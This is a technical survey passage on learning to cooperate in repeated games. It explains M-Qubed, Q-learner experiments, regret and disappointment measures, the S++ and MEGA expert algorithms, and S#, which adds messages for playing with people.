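M-Qubed (short for "Max or Minimax Q-learning") combines the high starting aspirations of satisficing with the table of a Q-learner. *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2005) introduced it, and *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) revised it. M-Qubed is given its own payoff for every outcome and observes the partner's moves, but it isn't given the partner's payoffs. Its memory normally covers one round, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it fills in the same eight-entry table as a Q-learner. Its update differs only in using the average of the entries for the next situation, weighted by its probability of choosing each action, instead of the highest entry. This gives more accurate values when the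 learner has to randomise, as in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

Every entry starts at the highest value it could possibly have. With d = 0.95 and a top payoff of 5, this is 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth only 3/0.05 = 60 and permanent mutual defection 20, so the entries fall as M-Qubed learns from play. At a learning rate of 0.1, a round of mutual defection lowers an entry from 100 to 99.6. Since M-Qubed prefers the action whose entry has fallen least, it keeps returning to actions it has tried less often. If both players cooperate steadily, the entry for cooperating stops falling at 60, because 3 + 0.95 × 60 = 60. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation can fall further. Once the situation that follows a lone defection is worth only 57, defecting is worth 5 + 0.95 × 57 ≈ 59.2, which is less than 60.

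A learner whose entries start at 20 may never get this far. If it cooperates once and the partner defects, its entry for cooperation falls toward 0 + 0.95 × 20 = 19, and cooperation now looks worse than defection. Crandall and Goodrich remarked in 2008 that M-Qubed is a more complicated version of the S-algorithm, and its falling table entries play much the same role as a falling aspiration.

Optimism is risky with a partner who never cooperates, so M-Qubed also limits its losses. In the 2011 version, it chooses between two rules at random in each round:

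- The best-response rule takes the action with the highest entry, provided that this entry exceeds the value of getting the maximin payoff for ever (20 in the example). Otherwise it plays the maximin strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect.
- The cautious rule also takes the action with the highest entry, until the learner's accumulated loss reaches a set tolerance. After that it plays the maximin strategy for ever. The loss is the amount by which the learner's total payoff falls short of the maximin value times the number of rounds.

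The probability of using the cautious rule is (loss/tolerance)¹⁰. It is about 0.1% when the loss is half the tolerance and 35% when the loss is nine tenths of it. Once the loss reaches the tolerance, the probability becomes 1 and stays at 1.

This permanent switch makes the guarantee easy to prove. Before it, the learner can lose at most the tolerance plus one bad round, and afterwards it expects to lose nothing more. Its expected average payoff after t rounds is therefore at least

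maximin value − (tolerance + maximin value)/t,

which approaches the maximin value whatever the partner does. The 2005 version had a similar guarantee in the long run, but it could switch back and forth between its two rules, depending on which had been paying better.

The guarantee is of little use in a short game. With the settings of the 2011 experiments, the tolerance in the Prisoner's Dilemma is between 1,000 and 2,000 points on the scale used here. A player who cooperates with a permanent defector loses 1 point a round compared with defecting, so the switch can't happen before round 1,000. M-Qubed would usually stop cooperating earlier because its table entries had fallen, but the theorem can't be used to predict when. A run of unlucky exploration can also trigger the switch, and M-Qubed then plays its maximin strategy for ever, even if another strategy would earn more points.

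### Which partners M-Qubed learned to cooperate with

The theorem concerns only the maximin value. The evidence that M-Qubed cooperates comes from simulations, and it is strong when M-Qubed plays copies of itself. In the 2005 experiments, two copies learned to cooperate in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 3 each. They also learned to cooperate in Chicken and to reach the riskier but better outcome in the Stag Hunt. In 2011 Crandall and Goodrich ran ten games for 300,000 rounds each. In nine of the ten games, copies of M-Qubed earned payoffs close to the Nash bargaining solution over the last 10,000 rounds.

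The exception was a game in which only one player can score in a round, so a fair bargain requires taking turns. M-Qubed didn't reliably learn to take turns with one round of memory. It did with a longer memory, but each extra remembered round multiplies the number of situations by four and slows learning.

Crandall and Goodrich also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. When the entries started at random values, copies of M-Qubed cooperated much less. Removing the maximin strategy did not clearly affect how well copies cooperated, but the strategy was essential in Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who knew M-Qubed's probabilities. The full algorithm recovered to its maximin payoff after about 3,500 rounds, while the version without the maximin strategy kept losing for the whole game.

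M-Qubed also explores, by making random moves, only when it hasn't recently been in a situation with one of the highest values in its table. Two copies that cooperate steadily therefore stop exploring, which avoids the repeated retaliation that random defections can cause. In the 2005 experiments, ordinary Q-learners also did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they eventually stopped exploring.

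M-Qubed earned less on average with other algorithms than with copies of itself. Crandall and Goodrich paired it with 16 other learning algorithms and with itself, again for 300,000 rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its average payoff over all 17 partners was about 1.5 on the scale used here. None of the other algorithms averaged more, but 1.5 is much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the 3 that M-Qubed earned with its copies. Most of these partners pursued short-term gains and would not cooperate, so M-Qubed was often right to stop trying to cooperate with them.

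M-Qubed's tendency to compromise was a disadvantage in some games. In one coordination game, both players want to match but prefer different actions, and each receives 1 for matching on its preferred action and 0.5 for matching on the other. M-Qubed averaged 0.67 in this game, and fictitious play averaged 0.94. The most successful algorithms kept playing the action that could earn them the most, and their partners adapted. Crandall and Goodrich had already acknowledged in 2005 that more intelligent partners could bully M-Qubed, and that it failed to reach cooperation with many other learners.

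### Ordinary Q-learners after long training

Q-learners with memory sometimes learn to cooperate without M-Qubed's additions. Economists became interested in them because pairs of them can learn to keep prices high. In the 2026 version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learners with people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone defector gets 50, a lone cooperator gets 12, two defectors get 25 each, and two cooperators get R each, where R is 32, 40 or 48. The discount factor is 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95.

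The researchers trained 1,000 pairs of learners from scratch for each of the twelve combinations. In the main setting, the learners remembered one round and had a learning rate of 0.15. They began by choosing entirely at random, and the chance of a random choice halved about every 30,000 rounds. Training ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds. The researchers then switched off learning and exploration and measured cooperation over 1,000 rounds. They compared the results with earlier laboratory data and new experiments with 240 people.

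The table gives the percentage of moves that were cooperative. In the column for more exploration, a learner would visit each entry in its own table 1,000 times on average through random choices alone, compared with 20 in the main setting.

| Discount factor | R | Q-learners, main setting | Q-learners, more exploration | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 31 | 27 | 68 |
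| 0.9 | 32 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 39 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 66 | 81 | 89 |
| 0.95 | 32 | 38 | 8 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 55 | 85 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 60 | 91 | 88 |

The game itself had the largest effect. Q-learners cooperated more when the reward R was higher and, with one exception, when the discount factor was higher, meaning that future payoffs counted for more. But the existence of a cooperative equilibrium was far from enough to make them cooperate. With R = 40, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain cooperation at any discount factor of 0.4 or more, yet at 0.75 the Q-learners almost never cooperated, while people did so 60% of the time. In the main setting, people cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve combinations of reward and discount factor, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. If anything, the comparison favours the algorithms, because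 the human figures include rounds in which people were still learning. In the 2023 version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues had found no clear answer as to whether people or algorithms cooperated more.

More exploration increased cooperation where it was already easy to sustain and reduced it where it was hard. At a discount factor of 0.95, more exploration raised cooperation from 55% to 85% with R = 40, but lowered it from 38% to 8% with R = 32. The learning rate had no simple effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 and R = 40, cooperation was about 39% at a learning rate of 0.15, but about 16% at 0.05 and 20% at 0.25. A designer who didn't know the game in advance therefore couldn't choose one setting that works well in all cases. Remembering two or three rounds instead of one affected cooperation less than the game did, and in the main setting it often lowered cooperation.

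The exception to the effect of the discount factor comes from a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. With R = 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, 64% of the Q-learners learned it. Two players using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, averaging 36.5 instead of 48. Kasberger and colleagues explain that it can arise when both learners at first defect in every situation, and the value of defecting after mutual defection falls until cooperating looks better. If both then try cooperating at about the same time, both get R and learn to cooperate after mutual defection but not in other situations. The strategy is easy to exploit once learning has stopped. Against a permanent defector, a player using it gets 12 and 25 in turn, an average of 18.5, although it could guarantee itself 25.

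With more exploration, many learners found a better strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. It works like satisficing with a fixed aspiration between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, except that a dissatisfied player always changes its move instead of choosing at random. If one of two such players defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, whereas two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating against each other. People in the experiments hardly used win-stay, lose-shift and relied mainly on tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which defects forever after a defection.

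These results also depend on each learner keeping the same partner throughout training. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled the learners within groups of ten, as laboratory experiments do with people, cooperation stayed below 10% unless the discount factor was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

### The time it takes

The methods in this family need little information, and with a suitable partner they can reach full cooperation. Their main weakness is that they learn slowly. In the human experiments, people played at most about 15 repeated games in two hours. At a discount factor of 0.95 a game lasts 20 rounds on average, so a participant might play 300 rounds in total, with several different partners. After 300 rounds, the Q-learners' chance of a random move was still above 99%. M-Qubed's eight entries start at 100 in the example, and each has to fall to about 60. This takes more than a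 hundred visits per entry, or roughly a thousand rounds in total.

The S-algorithm is faster in the Prisoner's Dilemma, taking a little over a hundred rounds when its aspiration starts at 5, but most people would still lose patience with it because it behaves almost randomly until then. Its search also slows down quickly as games get larger. Two dissatisfied players with two actions each choose a particular pair of actions one time in four, but with ten actions each, the chance falls to one in a hundred. S++ keeps the aspiration level but shortens the search by using it to choose among ready-made strategies, which already include ways to offer a deal and punish a deviation.

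## Choosing among ready-made strategies: S++

An expert algorithm starts with a list of complete strategies, known as experts, and learns which of them to follow. An expert can be a simple rule such as "always defect", a trigger strategy with its own offer and punishment, or a small learning rule that keeps adapting during the game.

The main advantage of S++, Crandall's expert algorithm, is speed, because it chooses among only a few strategies. The version that later played against people had 13. By comparison, a player in the microgrid game faces 2,033 different situations. Even if it had only two actions in each and ignored earlier days, it would have 2²⁰³³ fixed policies to choose from, a number with more than 600 digits.

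The learner also finds out more from each trial. A Q-learner tries cooperation one move at a time, and one cooperative move against a defecting partner earns nothing. A learner that follows a trigger strategy for several rounds makes an offer, punishes a refusal and repeats the offer, so it sees how the partner responds to the whole plan. But the learner does badly if no strategy on the list suits the partner, and even with a good list, it has to find the right one while the partner reacts to the search.

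### Judging a learner whose partner reacts

Researchers usually judge expert algorithms by their regret, which is what the best single expert would have earned against the partner's actual moves, minus what the algorithm earned. This measure suits a gambler choosing among slot machines, the example in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, because the machines don't change their payouts in response to the gambler. But a partner in a repeated game may well change its behaviour in response to the algorithm's moves.

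Suppose a player cooperates with tit-for-tat for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and earns 300. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so the player's regret is 200, even though tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector. A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Defecting was the best reply to the moves tit-for-tat made in that game, so this player has zero regret and ranks above the player who earned 300 when the two are compared by regret.

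This affects play as well as scoring, because many algorithms use regret to decide what to do. De Farias and Megiddo pointed out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003) that such an algorithm learns to defect against tit-for-tat because it cannot connect the partner's cooperation with its own. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, note that if both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma keep their regret low, their average play converges to mutual defection.

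In his 2014 paper, Crandall proposed a different measure, which he called disappointment. It is what the best expert would have earned if the player had followed it from the first round, with the partner reacting to it, minus what the player actually earned. In the example, the better of the two experts is "always cooperate", which earns 300. The cooperator's disappointment is 0 and the defector's is 300 − 104 = 196. The best expert's earnings depend on the game, the partner and the list of experts, but not on how the player played, so of two algorithms with the same list, the one that earns more against a given partner has the lower disappointment.

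Crandall later learned that other researchers had proposed nearly the same measure under the name policy regret. Their version compares the player with fixed actions or sequences of actions, whereas his allows experts that learn. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and Marinov, 2018) describes settings in which any play that does well on policy regret must do poorly on ordinary regret, and vice versa. It also shows that this conflict disappears if both players use algorithms from a certain class. But according to Liu and colleagues, that result assumes a partner whose strategy doesn't depend on recent moves, which rules out tit-for-tat.

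Disappointment has two limitations. A player whose experts are all poor can have no disappointment and still earn very little. A player also can't calculate its disappointment during a game, because it doesn't know how the partner would have responded to the experts it didn't follow. An experimenter can find out by running the partner's algorithm again, so the measure is useful for comparing learners, but a learner can't use it to decide what to do next.

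### Why no learner can always match its best expert

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which Alice chooses A or B, and Bob chooses A, B or a safe action. Alice earns 2 if they match, 0 if one plays A and the other B, and 1 whenever Bob plays safe. One type of Bob plays A until Alice plays B, then plays safe forever. The other type does the same with A and B swapped.

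Alice's two experts are "always A" and "always B", and for each type of Bob one of them earns 2 a round. But Alice has to make her first move before she knows Bob's type, and a wrong first move reduces her payoff to 1 in every later round. The best she can do against both types is to toss a coin and stick with the result, which gives her an expected 1.5 a round. Whatever learning algorithm she uses, her expected payoff against one of the two types will be at least 0.5 a round below the better expert's.

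Crandall's own proof uses a harsher partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This partner cooperates for 100 rounds, then keeps cooperating if the player's moves matched a secret sequence and defects forever if they didn't. An expert that happened to play the sequence and then always defected would average close to 5 a round in a long game, but the player can't tell from the first 100 rounds that it should follow this expert. After a mismatch, the player can earn at most 1 a round.

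To avoid such cases, de Farias and Megiddo assumed a "flexible" partner, meaning that if the learner follows one expert for long enough, its average payoff approaches, at a known rate, a value that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that the partner's response depends only on the learner's last few policies. The learner can then find out how the partner responds to a policy by repeating it that many times.

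But many ordinary learners aren't flexible. Fictitious play chooses the best reply to all of the other player's past moves. If Alice has played A for 1,000 rounds and Bob uses fictitious play, he won't switch to B until she has played B for about 1,000 rounds. A 500-round test would suggest that B is worth 0, although it is eventually worth 2. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that testing each expert for longer doesn't solve this in general. Even if every expert would eventually reach a fixed average payoff after any history, Bob can keep increasing the time Alice has to commit to an expert before his behavior stabilizes. In the games used in the proof, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and her shortfall can approach 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

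Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed only if its partner is unable to react in a completely different way to every distinct history. Limiting how many rounds the partner remembers isn't enough, because players can encode older events in their recent moves. One of their algorithms comes with a guarantee if memories are limited, all players sometimes act at random and the partner's strategy changes slowly. A partner that plays tit-for-tat with occasional random moves would qualify. But under this guarantee, cutting the average shortfall to a tenth can take 10,000 times as many rounds.

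Crandall set a more practical goal, low disappointment within 1,000 rounds against the kinds of algorithm that a player is likely to meet.

### Two ways to choose an expert

*Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2004) describes EEE, an earlier algorithm that accounts for the time a partner needs to react. EEE divides the game into phases and follows a single expert throughout each phase. It usually picks the expert with the highest average payoff so far, but sometimes picks one at random. It counts only the payoffs an expert earned, not what it would have earned against moves the partner made at other times.

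In the original version, the chance of a random choice in phase i is 1/i, and an expert's first phase lasts one round, its second two rounds, and so on. Against a flexible partner, the long-run average payoff is at least that of the best expert. But the expected number of random choices in the first 1,000 phases is only about 7.5, too few to try 13 experts once each. De Farias and Megiddo show that other exploration schedules need far fewer phases for a given accuracy, though the algorithm still has to try poor experts to identify them.

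Exp3, another expert algorithm, is more likely to choose an expert the more that expert has earned so far. It has strong regret guarantees, but in a repeated game it switches experts frequently, which can prevent a partner from recognising any offer.

### How S++ chooses

S++ first rules out experts that could not earn enough even if the partner responded well. Crandall and colleagues list the 13 experts in the version that played against people.

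| Experts | What they do |
|---|---|
| Five trigger strategies | Each offers one target outcome and punishes deviations from it |
| Five followers | Each plays its part of one of the same outcomes and never punishes |
| One best-reply learner | Estimates the partner's habits and plans the best reply to them |
| One maximin strategy | Secures the maximin value |
| One preventative strategy | Tries to keep the two players' payoffs equal, so that deviating doesn't pay |

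The algorithm computes the targets as described in the earlier section on outcomes and punishments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one trigger strategy offers mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each player, and another demands an unequal deal worth 4 to S++ and 1.5 to the partner. The follower strategies include "always cooperate". The preventative strategy is meant for partners that can't connect a punishment with the move that caused it.

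Each expert has a potential, the average payoff that S++ could earn by following it. Under Crandall's 2014 rules, a trigger strategy's potential is what it earns if the partner accepts its offer. A follower's potential is its payoff from the outcome it follows if the partner appears to be offering that outcome, and 0 otherwise. The maximin strategy's potential is the maximin value, and the best-reply learner's is the payoff it currently expects from its best reply.

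S++ also has an aspiration level a, which starts at the highest potential of any expert. It then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate each expert's potential and keep only the experts whose potential is at least a.
2. Choose one of these experts by a satisficing rule. If the last expert earned at least the aspiration level and is still eligible, keep it. Otherwise keep it with a probability that falls as the shortfall grows, and in the remaining cases choose at random among the eligible experts.
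3. Follow the chosen expert for m rounds and record the average payoff R.
4. Update the experts and change the aspiration level to a(t + m) = Lᵐ × a(t) + (1 − Lᵐ) × R.

L has the same role as λ in the S-algorithm. Suppose S++ starts with a = 4 and demands the unequal deal, the partner refuses, and S++ averages R = 1 over m = 5 rounds. With L = 0.9, L⁵ is about 0.59, so the new level is 0.59 × 4 + 0.41 × 1 ≈ 2.77. The trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation has a potential of 3, so it is now eligible.

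The 2014 version keeps an expert that fell short with probability (R/a)ᵐ, where a is the already updated aspiration. Here that is (1/2.77)⁵, or about 0.6%, so S++ almost certainly makes a new choice. If the expert had averaged 2.8 over five rounds against an aspiration of 3, the probability would be 71%. This version follows an expert until some pair of moves occurs a second time, which takes at most five rounds when each player has two actions.

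Crandall used L = 0.99. At that value, if S++ keeps earning 1, its aspiration takes about 40 rounds to fall from 4 to 3, compared with 4 rounds at L = 0.9. A slower fall gives the partner more time to accept a demanding offer, but it also lengthens the conflict with a partner who refuses.

Once both players cooperate, the satisficing rule keeps them cooperating, as in the S-algorithm. The strategy that demands 4 remains eligible, but S++ doesn't return to it while satisfied. A learner that always looked for the best expert might try the demand again and provoke punishment.

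The 2014 version includes two further rules. One is a loss limit like M-Qubed's, set at 500 points on the scale used here. The other makes S++ follow the best-reply learner whenever that expert is eligible and has earned at least as much per round as any other eligible expert. This second rule mainly helps against partners that never adapt, such as one that moves at random.

Crandall also gives a limited guarantee for the pruning step. If no potential is set too low and S++ compares potentials with its lowest aspiration so far, then in the long run either the average payoff reaches the best expert's potential or that expert stays eligible permanently. The guarantee doesn't show that S++ will choose that expert. It also doesn't strictly apply to the tests, which used the current aspiration instead of the lowest one, although Crandall saw similar results with both.

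### Chicken, and whether bullying counts as cooperation

Crandall and colleagues show how S++ behaves with three partners in Chicken, averaged over 50 games each. When S++ plays a copy of itself, both start with a bullying strategy. Neither yields, so their aspirations fall and both switch to fair experts. Against Bully, S++ learns to yield because nothing else earns more. Against a learner that plans its best reply from the last two rounds, S++ keeps demanding the better outcome until the learner accepts the worse one. The older satisficing algorithm S, which lacks the pruning step, doesn't do this consistently because it stops demanding the better outcome too soon.

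The high starting aspiration delays the decision to yield. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a player who yields to Bully gets 1, and two players who both defect each get 0. If S++ starts with an aspiration of 4 and L is 0.99, an expert with a potential of 1 takes at least about 140 rounds to become eligible.

Crandall and colleagues define mutual cooperation as the Nash bargaining solution, and only the fair outcome between the two copies meets that definition. The weaker learner ends up with 1, its maximin value, so it gains nothing over what it could have guaranteed itself. The two payoffs add up to 5, compared with 6 if both had cooperated. The weaker learner is being exploited, even though it is making its best reply to a partner that will not give way.

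The result is consistent with the researchers' measure of success, which is a player's own total payoff. They treat mutual cooperation as something that usually helps raise that payoff. S++ reaches fair agreements with partners that insist on them. To make it treat weaker partners fairly, a designer would have to remove the trigger strategies that demand more than an equal share. Lowering the starting aspiration to 3 would not be enough, because a strategy with a potential of 4 would still be eligible. Without those strategies, S++ would earn somewhat less against partners that give in.

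### The comparison with other expert algorithms

In 2014 Crandall tested four ways of choosing among the same experts: Exp3, EEE, S and UCB1, another algorithm designed for slot-machine problems. The experts came from an earlier version of the list, which had 12 experts for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each algorithm played ten games against 12 partners, 50 times per pairing. Four partners never adapted, four were reinforcement learners, and four were the tested algorithms themselves. All payoffs were between 0 and 1.

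Without pruning, S usually had the lowest disappointment over the first 1,000 rounds, and Exp3 had the highest against every partner. None of the four algorithms did well against the reinforcement learners within that time. These algorithms spent many early rounds on unsuitable experts, and their behaviour kept changing while partners were trying to learn from it.

Crandall then added the aspiration-based pruning and the two further rules to all four algorithms. He marked the new versions with "++", hence the name S++. Average disappointment fell below 0.05 for each of them by round 1,000, and all four earned more over 50,000 rounds than any of the old versions. Most of the improvement came from the pruning, and the two further rules usually made only a small difference.

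In one exception, EEE did better without pruning during the first 100 rounds against Bully, because the experts that suit Bully often have low potentials and the optimistic, pruned version took longer to reach them.

In another test, S++ and EEE++ played in a tournament with six other algorithms, including M-Qubed, Godfather and Bully. The tournament used 50 randomly generated games with three actions per player. Over the first 100 rounds, Godfather had one of the two highest averages, but its lead over S++ was not statistically significant. After 1,000 rounds, S++ and EEE++ were ahead of all six others, and after 50,000 rounds they matched M-Qubed, which took far longer to learn.

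The tournament also included games in which the players had wrong estimates of each other's payoffs. Typical errors were 0.15 in one version and 0.30 in another, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Godfather and Bully, which each rely on one precomputed deal, lost much of their payoffs. S++ and EEE++ lost only a little because they could drop a deal that didn't work and try another.

S++ also ranked first or second on every measure in a later comparison of 25 algorithms. All of these results come from experiments with particular games and partners, so S++ could still do poorly against a new kind of partner.

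### MEGA: the same choice in longer games

In 2015 Crandall extended the approach to stochastic games with a method called MEGA, short for meta-gaming. MEGA computes a few experts from the description of the game and passes them to an expert algorithm such as S++ or Exp3. The expert algorithm picks one expert at the start of a round and follows it until the round ends, so it doesn't have to learn separately what to do in each situation.

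Reducing a large game to a few strategies could discard the useful ones. Crandall shows that the list retains three properties of the full game:

- Security: a player restricted to the list can still guarantee itself its maximin value, because the maximin strategy is on the list.
- Best response: if the partner's choices depend only on the current situation and never change, the list eventually contains a best reply. The best-reply learner finds it, given enough exploration.
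- Nash equilibria: each trigger strategy is one half of an equilibrium of the full game. If both players use trigger strategies with the same target, neither gains by deviating alone.

These properties concern which strategies are on the list, but an expert algorithm can still choose badly among them. The second property also doesn't cover partners such as tit-for-tat, whose moves depend on earlier play. Against such partners, S++ has to rely on its followers and trigger strategies.

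Crandall tested MEGA in three games: the microgrid game, a stochastic version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a block game. In the block game, two players take turns picking from nine numbered blocks until each has three. A player scores the sum of its numbers if its blocks form a valid set, for example all of one shape, and otherwise loses a quarter of that sum. In a single round, players who look after themselves get 18 each. If one player takes all the squares and the other all the triangles, and they swap shapes each round, each averages 25.

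The table gives average payoffs per round over 500 rounds, across all partners.

| Algorithm | Microgrid | Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma | Block game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA with S++ | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
| CFR | 21.19 | 9.75 | 20.83 |
| Best-reply learner alone | 20.95 | 8.52 | 19.46 |
| MEGA with Exp3 | 19.35 | 9.63 | 17.68 |
| FolkEgal | 19.35 | 10.07 | 15.98 |

S++ had the highest average in all three games. In the microgrid game, two copies of it averaged 32.2 a day, about one point less than two copies of FolkEgal. Against the five weakest algorithms it averaged 20.9, about eight points more than FolkEgal. It mostly used two experts, the best-reply learner and the trigger strategy with the egalitarian target, which is FolkEgal's strategy. It could therefore cooperate as FolkEgal does and switch to another strategy when the partner didn't respond.

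S++ averaged 28.0 against the five weakest partners in the block game, which again suggests that it exploited them. Taking turns gives each player 25 and is the Nash bargaining solution, so S++ could average more than 25 only if those partners averaged less.

Exp3 did much worse with the same experts. After 500 rounds, it still divided its time fairly evenly among them, while S++ had largely stopped using several. But the comparison doesn't show whether the satisficing rule is better than Exp3's rule, because only S++ had the pruning step. Adding that step to Exp3 helped it a great deal in the 2014 tests.

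In all three games, CFR earned the most over the first 50 rounds because it settled quickly for short-sighted outcomes that were easy to reach. S++ overtook it only later. In simulated populations where successful algorithms spread, S++ became the most common algorithm when interactions were long, but not when they were short. Computing time was a smaller obstacle. A 500-round game took S++ about 10 seconds in the microgrid game, 190 seconds in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 seconds in the block game. In the two slower games, most of that time came before the first round.

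### What S++ has to know

S++ needs a full description of the game before play begins, including both players' possible actions and payoffs and, in a stochastic game, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. It uses this description to compute its targets, punishments and potentials.

S++ also needs to observe the partner's moves. Without them, a trigger strategy can't detect and punish a deviation, and the best-reply learner can't estimate how the partner tends to play. The tests with wrong payoff estimates show that S++ can tolerate errors about the partner's payoffs, at least in games with one move per round. They don't cover errors about the rules of the game or the partner's moves.

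The partner sees only S++'s moves, so it has to infer from them whether a defection is a punishment that will soon end, a demand for the larger share, or a sign that S++ will no longer cooperate.

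## Cooperating with people: messages, trust and disclosure

S++ learns to cooperate with a copy of itself within 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But when Crandall and colleagues paired it with people in four repeated games, the two sides reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) appears to describe the same experiment. In it, 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and two games with three actions per player. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and the players didn't know how long it would last or who their partner was. S++ earned about as much with people as people earned with each other. Two copies of S++ earned more than two people did, but in Chicken their opening attempts to bully each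 other sometimes delayed the fair outcome beyond round 50. A person who meets the same opening has to guess why S++ keeps defecting.

Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more in repeated games when they can exchange cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't affect payoffs. Crandall and colleagues therefore added messages to S++ and called the result S# (pronounced "S sharp").

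### How S# talks

At the start of each round, both players send messages, and each sees the other's only after sending its own. Then they choose their actions. If the game doesn't allow messages, S# plays exactly as S++ does.

S# can describe its play because S++ chooses among strategies that are easy to put into words. A trigger strategy, for example, consists of an offer and a punishment, whereas the eight numbers in a Q-learner's table for the Prisoner's Dilemma are hard to turn into a proposal. S# gives each of its experts a state machine, which lists situations and the events that lead from one to another. When an event occurs, the state machine moves to the next situation and sends a phrase that goes with the move.

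*Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues, 2015) lists the phrases for an early version. The table follows a trigger strategy that offers a fair deal.

| Event | What the strategy does next | Message |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm selects this strategy | Plays its part of the deal | Proposes cooperation and threatens punishment |
| The round's payoff is satisfactory | Continues | "Excellent!" |
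| The partner profits from a deviation | Starts punishing | An insult, a reminder of the agreed move, and "You will pay for this!" |
| The punishment lowers the partner's payoff | Continues punishing | "Serves you right, jerk." |
| The partner has lost what it gained | Returns to the deal | "I forgive you" |

The same events that control the punishment also trigger the messages. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, the partner therefore gets the forgiveness message after two rounds of punishment.

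The follower strategies never punish, so their state machines contain complaints, such as "Friends do not do that to each other," but no threats. The early version also announced when it switched to another expert. If the switch cancelled a punishment it had threatened, it added "I'll let you off this time." Without such a message, a switch that is part of the algorithm's search can look irrational to a human partner.

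The phrases refer to fairness, satisfaction, punishment and forgiveness, so S# can use nearly the same ones in any game. In a game with one move per round, it proposes a plan by naming the actions. In a stochastic game, a plan can involve too many moves to list conveniently, so S# proposes to cooperate, or says which player should get the higher payoff, and relies on the partner to work out the moves.

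### How S# uses the partner's proposals

S++ considers only experts whose potential is at least its aspiration level. S# also requires the expert's plan to fit the partner's latest proposal. If no expert meets both requirements, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

Suppose S# has an aspiration level of 2.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, worth 3, is eligible, and so is the one that demands an unequal deal worth 4. If the partner proposes mutual cooperation, S# considers only experts that aim for it. At an aspiration level of 3.5, no such expert is eligible, and the proposal has no effect. A partner's message can therefore shorten the search, but it can't make S# settle for less than its current aspiration level.

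A dishonest partner could propose mutual cooperation in every round and then defect, and S# would keep accepting as long as its aspiration level was at most 3. To limit the damage, S# considers a partner's proposals less often the more the partner has failed to follow them.

S# also stops sending messages if its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues explain that honest messages reveal what S# is about to do, which a hostile partner can exploit, and that people also use silence to punish and to show displeasure.

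### Comments and plans

Crandall and colleagues ran three user studies totaling 220 participants and 472 repeated games. The early version that Oudah and colleagues tested could talk but ignored what the person said. It played two stochastic games with people. One was a maze version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two cooperators got 16 points each, two defectors got 7 each, and a lone defector got 22 while its partner got 0. The other was the Block Game, where the best fair solution is to take turns collecting all the squares.

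In a first experiment with 48 people, nobody could communicate. In a second, with another 48, human partners could talk to each other. A small humanoid robot in front of the participant delivered the algorithm's messages. In one condition the robot only commented on what had happened, while in the other it also announced plans, such as an offer or a coming punishment. The table shows how many of the 12 pairings in each condition had settled on the best cooperative solution after about 50 rounds. The half points apparently come from pairings that fell between two outcomes.

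| Who played with a person | Maze game | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, no talking | 3 | 2 |
| Another person, talking | 12 | 7 |
| S++, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| S++, comments only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| S++, comments and plans | 9.5 | 9 |

Sending comments alone made little difference. When the algorithm also sent plans, it earned significantly more in the last ten rounds than the silent version, and in the second half of the Block Game it averaged more than people did when playing each other. Participants also rated it as more intelligent than the version that only commented, although both versions chose their moves with the same algorithm.

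The silent and talking conditions also differed in that only people in the talking conditions saw a robot and knew what they were playing with. This can't explain the gap between the two talking conditions, since both used the robot, but the size of that gap is uncertain because each condition had only 12 people.

### The last study

In the last study, Crandall and colleagues used the full version of S#, which could also respond to proposals. They paired 66 volunteers with each other and with S# through a computer interface that hid who the partner was. The pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. Players could send messages in only some conditions.

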